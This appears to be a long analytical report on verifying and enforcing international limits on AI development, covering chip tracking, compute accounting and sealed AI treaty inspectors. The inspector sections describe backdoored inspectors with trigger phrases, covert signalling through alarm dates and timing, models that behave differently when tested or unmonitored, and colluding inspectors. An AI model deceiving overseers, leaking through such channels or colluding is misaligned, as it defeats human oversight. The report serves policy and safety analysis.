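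| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Need development, though some could fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and other physical signs | Need development and trusted computers for analysis | Small violations could fall within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Nearly ready | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
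| Interviews | Staff answers to inspectors' questions | Nearly ready | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacking | In use for other treaties | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

If three layers of monitoring each had a 50 percent chance of exposing a violation and were independent, together they would have an 87.5 percent chance. In practice the chance would probably be lower, because a government that hid a data centre from inspectors would also hide the centre's staff from interviewers.

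### Declaring and locating the chips

Companies would begin by declaring the large groups of chips they own, preferably in a register that lists each chip. Rivals might accept this even though an enemy could use the register to choose targets. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, and data centres are less sensitive. Information about how companies use the chips needs more protection, because it includes the trained models and the methods behind them.

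Inspectors would visit the declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments allowed it (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 report for MIRI).

In the longer term, chips might report their own locations. A server at a known place would send a signal and measure how long the chip took to reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answered within two milliseconds could be at most 300 kilometres away. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key stored inside it. A cheat might extract the key and put it in a cheap device at the declared address, then move the chip somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart therefore expect this method to need better protection against tampering than current chips have.

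Inspectors would track chips more closely than buildings. A government might conceal a data centre, or spread a project over many small ones, but it would still have to get the chips from a narrow supply chain that inspectors can watch. They would follow new chips from the factory and find older ones through declarations and visits. This uses the bottleneck that Gwern described but lets the factories keep running.

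The older chips are a serious gap. If inspectors missed just 1 percent of the chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, nearly 40,000 would be unaccounted for, well above the "thousands" that Baker and colleagues count as a large project. Smuggling adds to the problem. Scher and Thiergart suggest that export controls could help by keeping most chips in a few countries, so fewer governments would have to cooperate. This would be easier to arrange with the countries that have the chips than with those left out.

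### Checking what the chips do

A company that reported using its chips to train a particular model would give inspectors the code, the data and copies of the model saved at regular intervals during training. The inspectors would choose some intervals at random, repeat those parts of the training on computers they trusted, and check whether they got approximately the same result.

Inspectors would need to repeat only a small part of the training. If a company divided its training into 1,000 segments and falsified 100 of them, inspectors who repeated 30 segments would have about a 96 percent chance of choosing at least one false one. Recognising that a segment is false is harder, because researchers have found ways to pass such tests with made-up records, without doing the training. Baker and colleagues list better tests among the main unsolved problems.

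The company would not want to give its model and code to a rival government. Baker and colleagues suggest a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that the inspectors supply and guard inside a building the host controls. The inspectors know that nobody has altered the computers, and the host can make sure that only the agreed answer leaves the building. Arms control specialists call this an information barrier, which lets an inspector examine secret material without taking any of it away. The cover over the warheads in New START inspections served a similar purpose.

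The inspectors could also use the trusted cluster to test whether a model follows the rules, for example by checking that it won't help someone make a biological weapon. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of such tests is still at an early stage. Even perfect verification could show only that a model passed a test, which may not prove it is safe.

Next, inspectors would have to rule out secret work on the same chips. They could use electricity meters to estimate how much computing a site had done, then subtract the work they had already checked. If too little remained for a forbidden project, the site would pass.

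Compute accounting is convincing for very large projects, but much less so for the smaller ones that MIRI also wants to forbid. MIRI's draft agreement limits training to 10²⁴ operations. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, a run of that size takes about 29,000 chip-days (one chip-day is one chip running for one day). A site with 10,000 chips provides 3.65 million chip-days a year, so an accounting error of only 1 percent would leave room for a run above the limit. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take nearly 80 percent of the site's chip-days for the year, and inspectors could hardly miss it.

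Network taps would provide more detail by copying a random sample of the data moving between chips, which inspectors could compare with what the declared work should produce. Baker and colleagues warn that a rival could design a tap to spy on the host or sabotage the site, so both sides would have to examine the design and check samples of the finished devices.

Scher and Thiergart also recommend the simpler approach of making the forbidden work impractical. Chips training a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while a chip answering users' questions sends out only a little text. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but give each group a very slow connection to the outside. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. This would probably need only minor changes to existing technology,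 and inspectors would not have to see any code.

The idea is promising for a treaty that limits training, but it does little to control what the chips do with models that already exist. A developer could use chips reserved for answering questions to run thousands of AI researchers, the activity that might cause an intelligence explosion. Baker and colleagues discuss how to check the outputs of finished models, but this raises further problems, such as storing enormous amounts of sensitive data and repeating calculations that don't always give exactly the same answer.

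In theory, the chips themselves could provide the best evidence. Secure boot prevents a chip from running unapproved system software, and the approved software could sign a record of everything the chip did. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties give encrypted data to a program that both have examined, without either seeing the other's data. The UK AI Security Institute has already piloted this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests.

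But the security record of such features is poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high certification. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the technologies these features depend on. Engineers usually can't repair a flaw once the chip has left the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. These failures involved individual researchers with small budgets, whereas under a treaty the features would have to withstand a government that owned the chips and could take them apart.

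### Finding hidden sites

A government could also cheat by building an undeclared data centre, which is easier to hide than a chip factory. An H100 chip uses up to 700 watts, so 5,000 of them need about 3.5 megawatts before cooling, a small fraction of what a chip factory uses. The data centre could look like any other warehouse or sit inside a military base. Tracking chips from the factory is therefore very important, with satellite images and intelligence work as a backup.

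Distributed training makes the search harder because it lets several smaller data centres train one model over long-distance connections. Scher and Thiergart expect most developers to keep using a few giant sites while this is legal, since it is more efficient. A government cheating on a ban would probably accept the lower efficiency and spread its chips across smaller sites. They therefore think inspectors might have to monitor fairly small sites, including some with only 5,000 chips.

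The RAND scheme doesn't solve this for small projects. Baker and colleagues count a group of chips as large even if it is scattered over many places, but they exclude groups of fewer than a few thousand chips to avoid intruding on ordinary computing. MIRI's draft sets the limit at 16 chips. To enforce that limit, inspectors would need far more precise methods than the RAND scheme's and would have to enter many more buildings. Treaty drafters therefore have to choose between a limit that inspectors can check fairly well and a much stricter one that they probably can't.

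Manufacturers could also build chips that work only with a regularly renewed licence. A hidden site would soon become useless without renewals, even if inspectors never found it. This would help only with new chips, and whoever issued the licences could shut down another country's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any such shutdown.

### Questioning the staff

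Joy and Wilson had wanted scientists to report colleagues who broke the rules. The recent schemes keep this idea without requiring every researcher to take an oath. A verification body would offer staff a confidential way to report treaty violations. It could also interview them separately and look for contradictions. Baker and colleagues agree with Scher and Thiergart that these methods have strong precedents. The methods need little new technology, so governments could use them while engineers were still developing network taps and safer chips.

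The risk that someone will report a secret project grows with the number of people who know about it, and for a large project it is considerable even if almost everyone is loyal. If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting the project, the chance that at least one will do so is 18 percent with 20 people and 87 percent with 200.

A government could try to prevent leaks by choosing people it trusted, telling most of them nothing about the purpose of their work, and threatening their families. Baker and colleagues consider how to protect whistleblowers from state suppression, but an international body can do little for someone who can't leave the country. Better lie detectors might make interviews more reliable, though governments could also use them to find whistleblowers. As AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people who might reveal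 it.

These methods are also much less useful against small projects, because only a few people need to know about a small project. McGinnis saw scientists' own interests as a reason to give up on verification, since most scientists would ignore an oath. But a whistleblower programme can work against a large project even if 99 percent of its scientists would stay silent.

### How soon a scheme could work

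The two reports reach similar conclusions about readiness. Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement even if they needed to do so very soon, but only with great political will. Most of the technical methods would take years to develop, so until then inspectors would have to rely on direct access to data centres. A device that monitors a chip from inside a sealed enclosure might be ready sooner. They estimate that engineers could design and test one in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

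Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, including various ways to cheat. But they expect that governments could still get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress, and they want independent experts to attack each design before anyone relies on it. The case for such tests is convincing, because a plausible answer on paper is weak evidence that a system would withstand a major power with strong reasons to defeat it. Nuclear inspectors failed to find undeclared sites in their early years because their scheme worked well only where the host country cooperated.

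Shulman and Armstrong's prediction of extreme intrusion is therefore still partly right. With mature technology, inspectors could leave ordinary computers alone and learn very little about the models they checked. An immediate agreement would require governments to admit foreign inspectors to their most valuable data centres and let them question the staff. The reports are closer to the 2011 forecast than they first appear, because both make up for missing technology with more access.

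### McGinnis's argument today

McGinnis's claims about the garage and the college budget are no longer true of the most advanced AI, but they are still true of using or modifying a model that someone else has trained. Companies publish the weights of some powerful models (the numbers that determine how the models behave), and anyone can copy them. Scher and Thiergart suggest monitoring a dangerous model by keeping its weights inside a secure data centre and watching everything it does there. This is impossible once the weights are public. An agreement would have to prevent publication before a model became dangerous, because inspectors could not recover the copies afterwards.

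Published models also give a cheating developer a head start, because it can skip the most expensive stage of training and use its hidden chips to improve a model it has downloaded. This head start could be large, since published models can be only months behind the best closed ones, as Epoch AI's cybersecurity comparison showed.

The claim that there are many routes to AI has held up better. Researchers have changed their methods repeatedly since 2010 and can't be sure which will matter next. But so far the most successful methods have all used large amounts of computing power, which inspectors can look for whatever the algorithm. A method that needed little computing power would defeat the whole scheme. Berglas's argument from the small size of the human genome is a reason to take this possibility seriously, though it doesn't help predict when anyone might find such a method.

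More efficient training is a more predictable problem. Suppose a developer trains today's best model on 100,000 chips in three months. A hidden network with 5,000 of the same chips would need five years, even if it lost no efficiency by being spread out. But if better algorithms cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year, as in the earlier example, then in less than three years the hidden network would be able to train an equally capable model in three months. Faster chips would shorten the wait further.

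Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably can't hold back a given capability forever. They think its role is to monitor the most advanced projects, so that governments can understand each new capability and prepare defences before it spreads. If governments needed more time, they could limit chip production or restrict the large experiments that lead to better algorithms. Limiting chip production would be a milder version of what Berglas proposed and then abandoned.

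McGinnis was also too pessimistic about nuclear inspections. They have missed secret programmes but made cheating harder, and their record is much better than his phrase "beyond the capability" of international institutions suggests. He was right that researchers and companies have strong incentives to continue. Those incentives have grown with the industry, making a voluntary oath even less likely to work than in 2010.

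His conclusion therefore still applies to a permanent ban on AI research, which would require inspectors to look for small groups and ordinary computers. It applies much less to a limit on the largest training runs, which inspectors could probably check for some years if governments gave them access. An intelligence explosion would shorten that period, because AI systems that rapidly improved algorithms would also reduce the number of chips a cheat had to hide.

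## AI systems as treaty inspectors

Inspectors monitoring chips and data centres may not find hidden sites, and governments may not let them look closely at the sites they do find. Carl Shulman suggested that early AI systems could help with the first problem by searching surveillance data for signs of secret projects. For the second, he suggested a machine inspector that could examine all of a rival's secrets but report only treaty violations.

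### Two ideas from two papers

Sotala and Yampolskiy credit the surveillance idea to Shulman's 2009 paper on arms control. The idea isn't in that paper's abstract, but Brian Tomasik's *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* also cites the paper for the point that private developers will find it harder to stay hidden as government surveillance improves.

The idea of a machine inspector comes from a short report published the following year, Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). Shulman imagined groups of related emulations whose members would accept deletion to further the group's aims. A government could test copies of one emulation exhaustively, put them in staged situations and observe the software directly until it understood their loyalties. It could then make as many more copies as it needed and delete each one after a short time, before experience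 changed its values.

Shulman then considered two states that distrust each other, each governed by copies from a different group. Teams with members from both sides would inspect both countries. The inspectors would run inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering, and would jointly check the cameras and other feeds that supplied their information. Each member could independently alert the outside world through public messages too short to hide a code. The two countries would also regularly restore the inspectors from an earlier saved copy, erasing what they had learned since. Each country could then admit its rival's inspectors without fear that their knowledge would help in an attack, except as punishment for a violation.

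The original proposal uses teams of inspectors instead of a single one, and they report in short messages instead of a yes-or-no answer. Sotala and Yampolskiy broadened the proposal from emulations to machine intelligences in general, which weakens the case for trust. An emulation would share the character of a person others had known for years, but nobody knows a trained AI model that well.

### Searching for secret projects

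AI systems analysing surveillance data would look for pieces of evidence that mean little separately but are suspicious together. For example, a company that had declared no data centre might order large cooling units while several chip engineers moved to the same small town and stopped publishing. Human analysts could connect these facts if they already suspected the company, but they can't read every purchase record and message in a country.

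Human inspectors can manage without help from AI systems when they know where to look. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, recall that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years, watching every truck that left the gate to confirm that none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, propose checking nuclear forces through "cooperative technical means" instead of visits. A hidden data centre may be harder to find than missiles, which are large and kept at known bases, because it may look from above like any other warehouse.

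Screening a whole population can flag far more innocent people than guilty ones, even if the system is accurate. Suppose a system screens a billion people, of whom 2,000 work on secret projects. It correctly flags 99 percent of those 2,000 and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. Investigators would receive 1,980 correct names and about a million wrong ones, so only about one flagged person in 500 would be guilty. If they screened only 100,000 people with the relevant skills, including all 2,000, they would receive the same 1,980 correct names and about 98 wrong ones. A narrow search is more useful and less intrusive, if investigators can tell in advance whom to include.

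Shulman's 2010 design assigns the searching to the joint teams, which would "observe and test every member of the global citizenry for treaty violations". If each government searched its own population instead, its rival would have no reason to believe a report of no violations, and letting the rival search would give it all of the country's messages, including military ones.

### The objection from civil liberties

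Sotala and Yampolskiy called surveillance on that scale ethically problematic and doubted that the public would support it for the sake of AI risk alone. Shulman wrote that, within one country, a government could assign an emulated monitor to each of the other residents. It could use the monitors to enforce a liberal democratic constitution, or to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

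Limiting what a system reports gives only partial protection. An AI system that reads everybody's messages but reports only secret AI projects does less harm than a police officer who reads them, because it doesn't pass on most of the content. But the government that runs the system can change what it looks for, and might only have to rewrite a sentence of the instructions to search for dissidents instead of AI developers. Under a treaty, a rival government would have to agree to the change, which is a safeguard that domestic surveillance lacks. However, this safeguard covers only the jointly controlled analysis, and the host government would still own the cameras and wiretaps that supply the data.

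The philosopher Mark Walker argued in 2008 that a surveillance system has to respect privacy because people would otherwise sabotage it. He suggested that sensors could automatically edit out pictures of people and transmit only evidence of danger, such as a picture of a bomb. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought this seemed impossible to do effectively, because researchers had identified people from many supposedly anonymous datasets. The difficulty is worse for AI projects, because much of the evidence is about who people are, what they know and whom they meet.

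Other writers wanted surveillance to be mutual. Steve Mann and colleagues proposed "sousveillance", in which private citizens record the authorities. David Brin thought technology might lead to a "transparent society" that would have to redesign its institutions to preserve some privacy. Sousveillance could expose a violent police officer, but it would be little help against a secret analysis of people's messages, which citizens couldn't film.

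How much surveillance a treaty needs depends on how small a dangerous project can be. Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that cutting-edge research tends to require large investments, which less elaborate methods might detect. Baker and colleagues list the centralisation of power among the dangers of verification, which is another reason they chose to leave small collections of chips alone. As long as dangerous projects need thousands of chips, governments can monitor the chips without monitoring most people. The objection to surveillance will be much harder to answer if better algorithms let small groups do the same work.

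### A sealed inspection, step by step

The machine inspector doesn't require anyone to watch the public. It is for places that a government would open to a rival only if nothing secret could leave them. Combining Shulman's safeguards with later ones, an inspection might go as follows:

1. The two governments agree on an AI model, on the exact instructions it will receive and on two permitted answers, "compliant" and "violation".
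2. Both sides test the model and record a hash of the final version. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one number in the model.
3. Engineers from both sides load the model onto a computer in a sealed room in the host country, check the hash and disconnect the room from all networks.
4. The host supplies everything the rule covers, such as code, training records, internal messages and its own AI models.
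5. At a fixed time, the computer sends one of the two answers over a line that both sides can read.
6. The engineers cut the power, erase the memory and leave the hardware with the host. The next inspection starts from the original model.

Human inspectors remember what they see, so a government has to keep its secrets out of their sight. This need for secrecy is a large part of Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone", in which inspectors can't see enough to judge compliance without seeing too much. If engineers can reliably erase an AI inspector, the host can give it complete access and restrict only what it reports. Revealing capabilities can make a race more dangerous, and governments could use such an inspector to confirm each other's precautions without doing so.

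Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that such inspectors could have unlimited access to state secrets without endangering them. This is true only if the inspectors' answers do not reveal those secrets.

### How much the answers reveal

Each answer chosen from two options conveys at most one bit of information, so n answers convey at most n bits. This limit protects large secrets well. An AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains 16 trillion bits. A corrupt inspector that leaked one bit per second would need about 500,000 years to send the whole model.

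Small secrets, such as the location of a missile, are much less safe. If one side could choose a new question each time, twenty yes-or-no answers could single out one possibility among 2²⁰, or about a million. A country the size of China can be divided into a million squares about three kilometres across, so twenty well-chosen questions would be enough to find the square containing a particular missile. The governments therefore have to fix the question in advance.

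With a fixed question, an honest inspector reveals very little. If it finds a violation in 1 percent of inspections, each answer carries on average

H = −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits,

or about 30 bits over a year of daily inspections. All of this is information about compliance, which the treaty is supposed to reveal.

A dishonest inspector could use its answers as a code. It could send a 256-bit encryption key in 256 daily reports, but about half of them would have to be "violation", and the host would soon notice. A subtler inspector might raise at most one false alarm a year and use the date as the message. There are 366 possibilities, counting a year without an alarm, so this conveys log₂ 366, or about 8.5 bits, a year, and sending the key would take about thirty years. If the inspector could also choose the second at which its answer arrived, that choice would convey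 a further 16 bits, which is why the procedure fixes the time of day.

Even a truthful one-bit answer can tell a rival a great deal if the question is badly chosen, such as "Would their new missile defence work?" Shulman's short messages reveal more than one bit but are also more useful. A message of about 14 bits can name one of 1,000 sites and one of 10 rules, so human inspectors would know where to look.

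### The precedent of nuclear warheads

Nuclear negotiators faced the same conflict over warheads. A country that dismantles a warhead wants credit for it, but doesn't want the other side to learn how the warhead works. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, American officials studied this problem in the 1960s in a programme called Cloudgap. They found it difficult and possibly insurmountable, because even the least intrusive demonstration would have revealed many classified design details.

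Information barriers were one response. A detector measures the warhead, a computer compares the measurements with agreed criteria, and the inspector sees only a simple signal, such as a green or red light. But the equipment still contains the secret measurements, so the host has to trust that nobody has built in a way to extract them. The inspector also has to trust that the host hasn't rigged the signal.

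In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser and colleagues proposed a way to inspect warheads without measuring their secret design. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their physical version, the inspector sends neutrons through a warhead that both sides accept as genuine and through the one being inspected. Beforehand, the host secretly loads each detector with a count that, added to what the genuine warhead will produce, gives an agreed total. If the second warhead is identical, every detector ends up with about that total and the inspector sees a uniform image. If someone has removed material, a pattern appears. The host can't prepare special detectors for a fake, because the inspector chooses at random which detectors go with which warhead.

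Two years later, R. Scott Kemp and colleagues described a method that scrambles the measurements physically, without relying on electronics or software. Both methods have an important advantage over an AI inspector, because they rely on physics that each side can check for itself rather than on a machine's judgement. Their task is also simpler, since one genuine warhead can serve as the template for others, while no template exists for a forbidden AI project. Human experts or an AI would have to interpret code, messages and experimental plans to decide whether a research programme breaks the rules.

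### Language models as trusted intermediaries

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), by Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind, describes a similar arrangement for business and research, called a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The paper's simplest example is the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to know who is richer without disclosing their wealth. They agree on a model, an instruction, an input format and two permitted outputs, "first" and "second".

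The computer scientist Andrew Yao solved this problem in 1982 with cryptography, which gives much stronger guarantees. But cryptographic methods require a precise calculation, and nobody can write one for a question such as whether a laboratory's plans amount to research on superintelligence. A language model can at least try to answer such a question.

Another example is close to a treaty inspection. A regulator wants to check that a company handles private data safely, and the company wants to protect its business secrets. Both approve a model and a fixed instruction. The model reads the company's code and has access to its database, but can output only YES or NO.

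Such a model must be competent and trustworthy, and it must retain nothing it reads. The parties must also be able to control and verify its inputs and outputs. To illustrate full assurance, Shumailov and colleagues imagine a model built directly into hardware. Its users X-ray the machine and compare the images with blueprints. They put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, give it memory that they can erase, and switch it off and on to reset it. It can output only a number from 1 to 10.

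Ordinary chips fall well short of this. Shumailov and colleagues point out that, unlike secure processors, Nvidia's H100 and H200 don't keep data in their memory confidential and have no mechanism to ensure that no data remains after use. Operators would have to isolate them and switch them off between uses.

In September 2026, two researchers in Canada presented a working prototype in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026). They ran language models inside protected areas of an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. This prevents the computer's operator from reading the inputs. A model can still repeat the inputs in its answers, so the researchers trained the models to resist questions designed to extract secrets, and used another model to check each answer and rewrite any that revealed too much.

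Much of the design would suit a treaty. The hardware signs a record that ties each answer to a particular model, instruction and inputs, so a regulator can confirm how the answer was produced without reading the private data. Every answer takes the same time to produce, whatever its length. When the model searches a database, it reads all the records in a fixed order, so someone watching the computer can't tell which ones mattered. Duddu and He report negligible leakage of secrets and a loss of less than 6 percentage points on general tests of ability. Cryptographic methods of running such models privately can take hundreds of seconds per word or part of a word.

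These are encouraging results on an easy version of the problem. The models were small (7 to 9 billion parameters) and worked on encyclopaedia text in which software had already marked the details to protect. A laboratory would find it much harder to mark all its secrets in advance. Duddu and He also used the same model, Qwen3-8B, to filter the answers and to judge whether secrets had got through, so the judge may have missed the same secrets as the filter.

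The hardware is the main weakness for a treaty. Duddu and He assume that everyone trusts the manufacturer, and they exclude attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as a chip's timing. China would have little reason to trust a chip from Intel or Nvidia. The United States would have to worry about what Chinese engineers could do to a chip in their own building, because the security features of such chips have a poor record.

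### Who builds the inspector

Precedent suggests that the parties to an agreement would want to verify compliance themselves. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* covers 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. In agreements between two states, the states checked each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements among more than two, they did so under 53 percent of mechanisms, and a treaty body or another outside organisation did the checking under the rest.

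If one side built the model, its developers could secretly train it to favor their side, for example by answering "compliant" whenever a document contained a certain phrase, or by raising a false alarm just before a summit. Tests would probably miss this unless they happened to include the trigger. Shumailov and colleagues assume that someone has checked the model for known backdoors, but unknown ones could remain. A neutral country could build the inspector instead, but it would need a very capable model of its own, and each side might suspect that country of helping the other.

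Shulman's joint teams are a better solution. Each side could contribute its own inspector, and both would examine the same evidence. The result depends on how the governments combine the two inspectors' answers. Suppose each inspector detects 90 percent of violations and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of compliant cases, and their mistakes are independent. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 inspections that included one real violation.

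| Rule for raising an alarm | Chance of detecting the violation | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| There is only one inspector | 90% | 10 |
| Either of two inspectors reports a violation | 99% | 20 |
| Both inspectors report a violation | 81% | 0.1 |

Shulman proposed letting each AI inspector on a joint team raise the alarm independently. An inspector would achieve nothing by covering up for its makers, because the other could still report them. However, a hostile inspector could raise false alarms on purpose. Requiring both inspectors to agree would almost eliminate false alarms, but each side's inspector could then veto any finding against its own government, which would make the system useless between two rivals.

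The governments would also have to trust the computer that the AI inspectors ran on. The practical equivalent of X-raying the machine is scanning a chip to check that it matches its published design. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

### Deception by the host

A sealed AI inspector has only the information the host supplies. It could read every file in a laboratory and correctly answer "compliant" for that laboratory while the forbidden work continued in another building. Governments would still have to track chips to know which buildings to inspect.

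A dishonest host could also practise on its own copy of the inspector, which it is likely to have because both sides must examine the model before they can trust it. The host could show its copy thousands of versions of an incriminating document until it found wording that the model passed. Shumailov and colleagues warn that public models have this weakness. The governments could approve fifty different models and choose one at random on the day of the inspection, although wording that gets past one model may get past many others.

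Erasing the inspector after each visit also makes cheating easier, because the next inspector can't compare this month's records with last month's. A host could show the same chips at two sites or rewrite its history. Duddu and He use hashes to record what their models have read. An inspector could similarly publish a hash of the records after each visit, which the next inspector could use to check that nobody had altered them. The host would have to calculate the hash too, to make sure that the inspector hadn't sent a secret in its place.

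### False alarms and proof of erasure

A bare answer of "violation" is hard to act on. The accused government will deny it, and the inspector can't reveal its evidence without breaking the secrecy that made the inspection acceptable. False alarms make this worse. In the earlier example, if either inspector can raise the alarm, about 20 of every 21 alarms are false, even though each inspector correctly clears 99 percent of compliant sites. The first response to an alarm should therefore be routine and easy to carry out. The governments could agree beforehand to send a few human experts, or to let a fresh inspector examine the same records with a longer list of permitted answers.

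Both sides also need proof that the inspector is gone, for different reasons. The host wants to protect its secrets, and can do so by keeping the hardware and destroying it. The other side worries that the host will keep the inspector with its memory intact, find out which evidence it relied on and prepare a better disguise. Engineers from both countries could destroy the machine together, but every visit would then require a new computer, and nobody could check a disputed answer afterward. If the inspector raises an alarm, the governments might do better to keep the machine until the dispute is settled, locked in a room that neither can enter alone.

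### Whether present models are reliable enough

Shumailov and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as a checker, with poor results. They gave it 1,000 random networks of 5 to 25 coloured points and asked it to confirm that no two connected points had the same colour. Its approvals were right 83 percent of the time, but it approved only 14 percent of the correct colourings. If a correct colouring stands for compliance, such an inspector would wrongly accuse about six of every seven compliant hosts.

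Models have improved so much since then that the score is a poor guide to what they can do in 2026. A more lasting lesson is that the model did better at writing a program to check the colouring than at checking it directly. When a rule is exact, such as a limit on the number of operations in a training run, an ordinary program that both sides can read is a better way to check compliance than a language model. Governments need a language model only for evidence that no one can reduce to a calculation.

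An AI inspector's trustworthiness is harder to establish than its skill. Shumailov and colleagues accept that making sure models operate as intended remains a challenge. Researchers have also found that some models act differently when they recognise a test or can avoid a monitor, so good behaviour in trials is only partial evidence of how a model would behave in a real inspection.

A government might trust a weak model because it seemed incapable of elaborate deception. But recognising a carefully disguised project among millions of documents would take a very capable model, so this reason for trust would weaken as models became more useful.

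Using several inspectors helps less if they influence one another. An inspector that was covering up for its makers might persuade the other to overlook a violation, so the governments should run the two on unconnected computers until each has given its answer.

Keeping the inspectors separate would not correct mistakes that the models shared from the start. Two models trained on much the same text may overlook the same disguised project. If each had a 90 percent chance of detecting a project and their mistakes were identical, adding the second inspector would leave the chance of detection at 90 percent instead of raising it to 99.

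Present models are therefore better suited to helping human inspectors than to replacing them. A model that flags suspicious records can be useful even if it is often wrong, because people can check what it finds. A wrong answer of "compliant" is more dangerous, since nobody would normally check it. Governments could test for missed violations by planting fake ones among the records. If the model caught all of 300 randomly chosen fakes, they could be 95 percent confident that it missed fewer than 1 percent of violations of that kind. But a government hiding a real project would probably disguise it more carefully than the testers disguised their fakes.

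## Enforcement when a cheat could outgrow any punishment

Finding a secret AI project is useful only if somebody can then stop it. Under most arms treaties, countries have time to decide how to respond to a violation. A country that catches its rival with too many missiles can build more of its own, impose sanctions or leave the treaty, and it will have much the same options a year later. Shulman and Armstrong warned in 2011 that AI might not allow such a delay, because a state that secretly completed an intelligence explosion could become strong enough to withstand any later sanctions.

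### The breakout condition

The warning amounts to a condition on timing. Other governments can stop a cheat only if

time to detect + time to respond < time to breakout.

Detection time runs from the start of the forbidden work until other governments know enough to act, and response time runs from then until the work stops. Breakout time runs from the start of the work until the project has made its owner too strong to stop. The numbers in this table are invented.

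| Case | Months to detect | Months to respond | Months to breakout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden data centre; rivals can seize its chips | 8 | 4 | 24 | Rivals stop it with a year to spare |
| The same data centre; rivals rely on sanctions | 8 | 18 | 24 | It finishes two months before the sanctions work |
| AI systems speed up the research; rivals can seize its chips | 8 | 4 | 6 | It finishes two months before anyone finds it |

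Faster sanctions would be enough in the second case. In the third, no response would help unless inspectors found the project within two months.

Detection is a matter of chance. If inspectors have a 12.5 percent chance of finding the project each month, they will take eight months on average. In the first case, a discovery is useful during the first 20 months, and inspectors have a 93 percent chance of making one in that time. In the third case, they have two months and a 23 percent chance. Suppose a government would lose twice as much if its rivals stopped the project as it would gain if the project succeeded. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of being stopped is below one in three, so the agreement deters it in the first case but not in the third.

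A comfortable margin can also disappear quickly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of MIRI's draft agreement, cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. If breakout time fell at the same rate, the 24 months in the first case would shrink to 12 in less than eight months, and the agreement would no longer work. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery would cut 24 months to just over three, perhaps with no warning.

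Governments could lengthen the breakout time instead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that their plan leaves too many chips in existence, so a country that abandoned the agreement might succeed before others could intervene. If governments dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this because people would lose the safe uses of existing AI.

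### A leading power that makes everyone go slow

Most early answers relied on an enforcer that no cheat could outgrow. In Shulman and Armstrong's "go slow" proposal, the enforcer would be the power or powers that first gained a decisive advantage from AI. The enforcer's AI could search for violations and respond much faster than a government, and every other project would start far behind.

The leader would first have to build an AI powerful enough to dominate its rivals and keep it under control. If this took an intelligence explosion, the rules would take effect only after the most dangerous step. But a weaker system might be enough. In *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin and Denkenberger cite Kaj Sotala's argument that an AI that did not improve itself could still gain a decisive advantage if it was good enough at designing weapons or planning political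 strategy. A superpower might gain the advantage most easily, because it could combine the AI with its intelligence services, wealth and nuclear weapons.

They also give a reason to hope that the first project would be careful. The Manhattan Project's scientists took the risk of a global catastrophe seriously, but later nuclear programmes were less cautious. The Soviet Union exploded a bomb over its own troops. Workers assembling India's first bomb dropped explosives intended for it, though these did not go off. These examples are weak evidence about AI. The Soviet explosion, for instance, was a military exercise with a finished weapon, so it shows little about how carefully scientists had developed it.

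Nobody outside the leading countries would have consented to the arrangement, and a nuclear-armed rival might refuse to obey. Rodriguez reports the view of Lalwani and Winter-Levy that even a first strike that was 95 percent effective would not change the stakes. Against a country with 600 warheads, such a strike would leave 30. A leading country might therefore impose rules on weaker states by force, but would probably have to persuade the nuclear powers. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that a superintelligent AI might persuade them by finding agreements that benefit everyone. They also warn that treating the first AI as a tool of conquest would encourage states to develop AI for military use.

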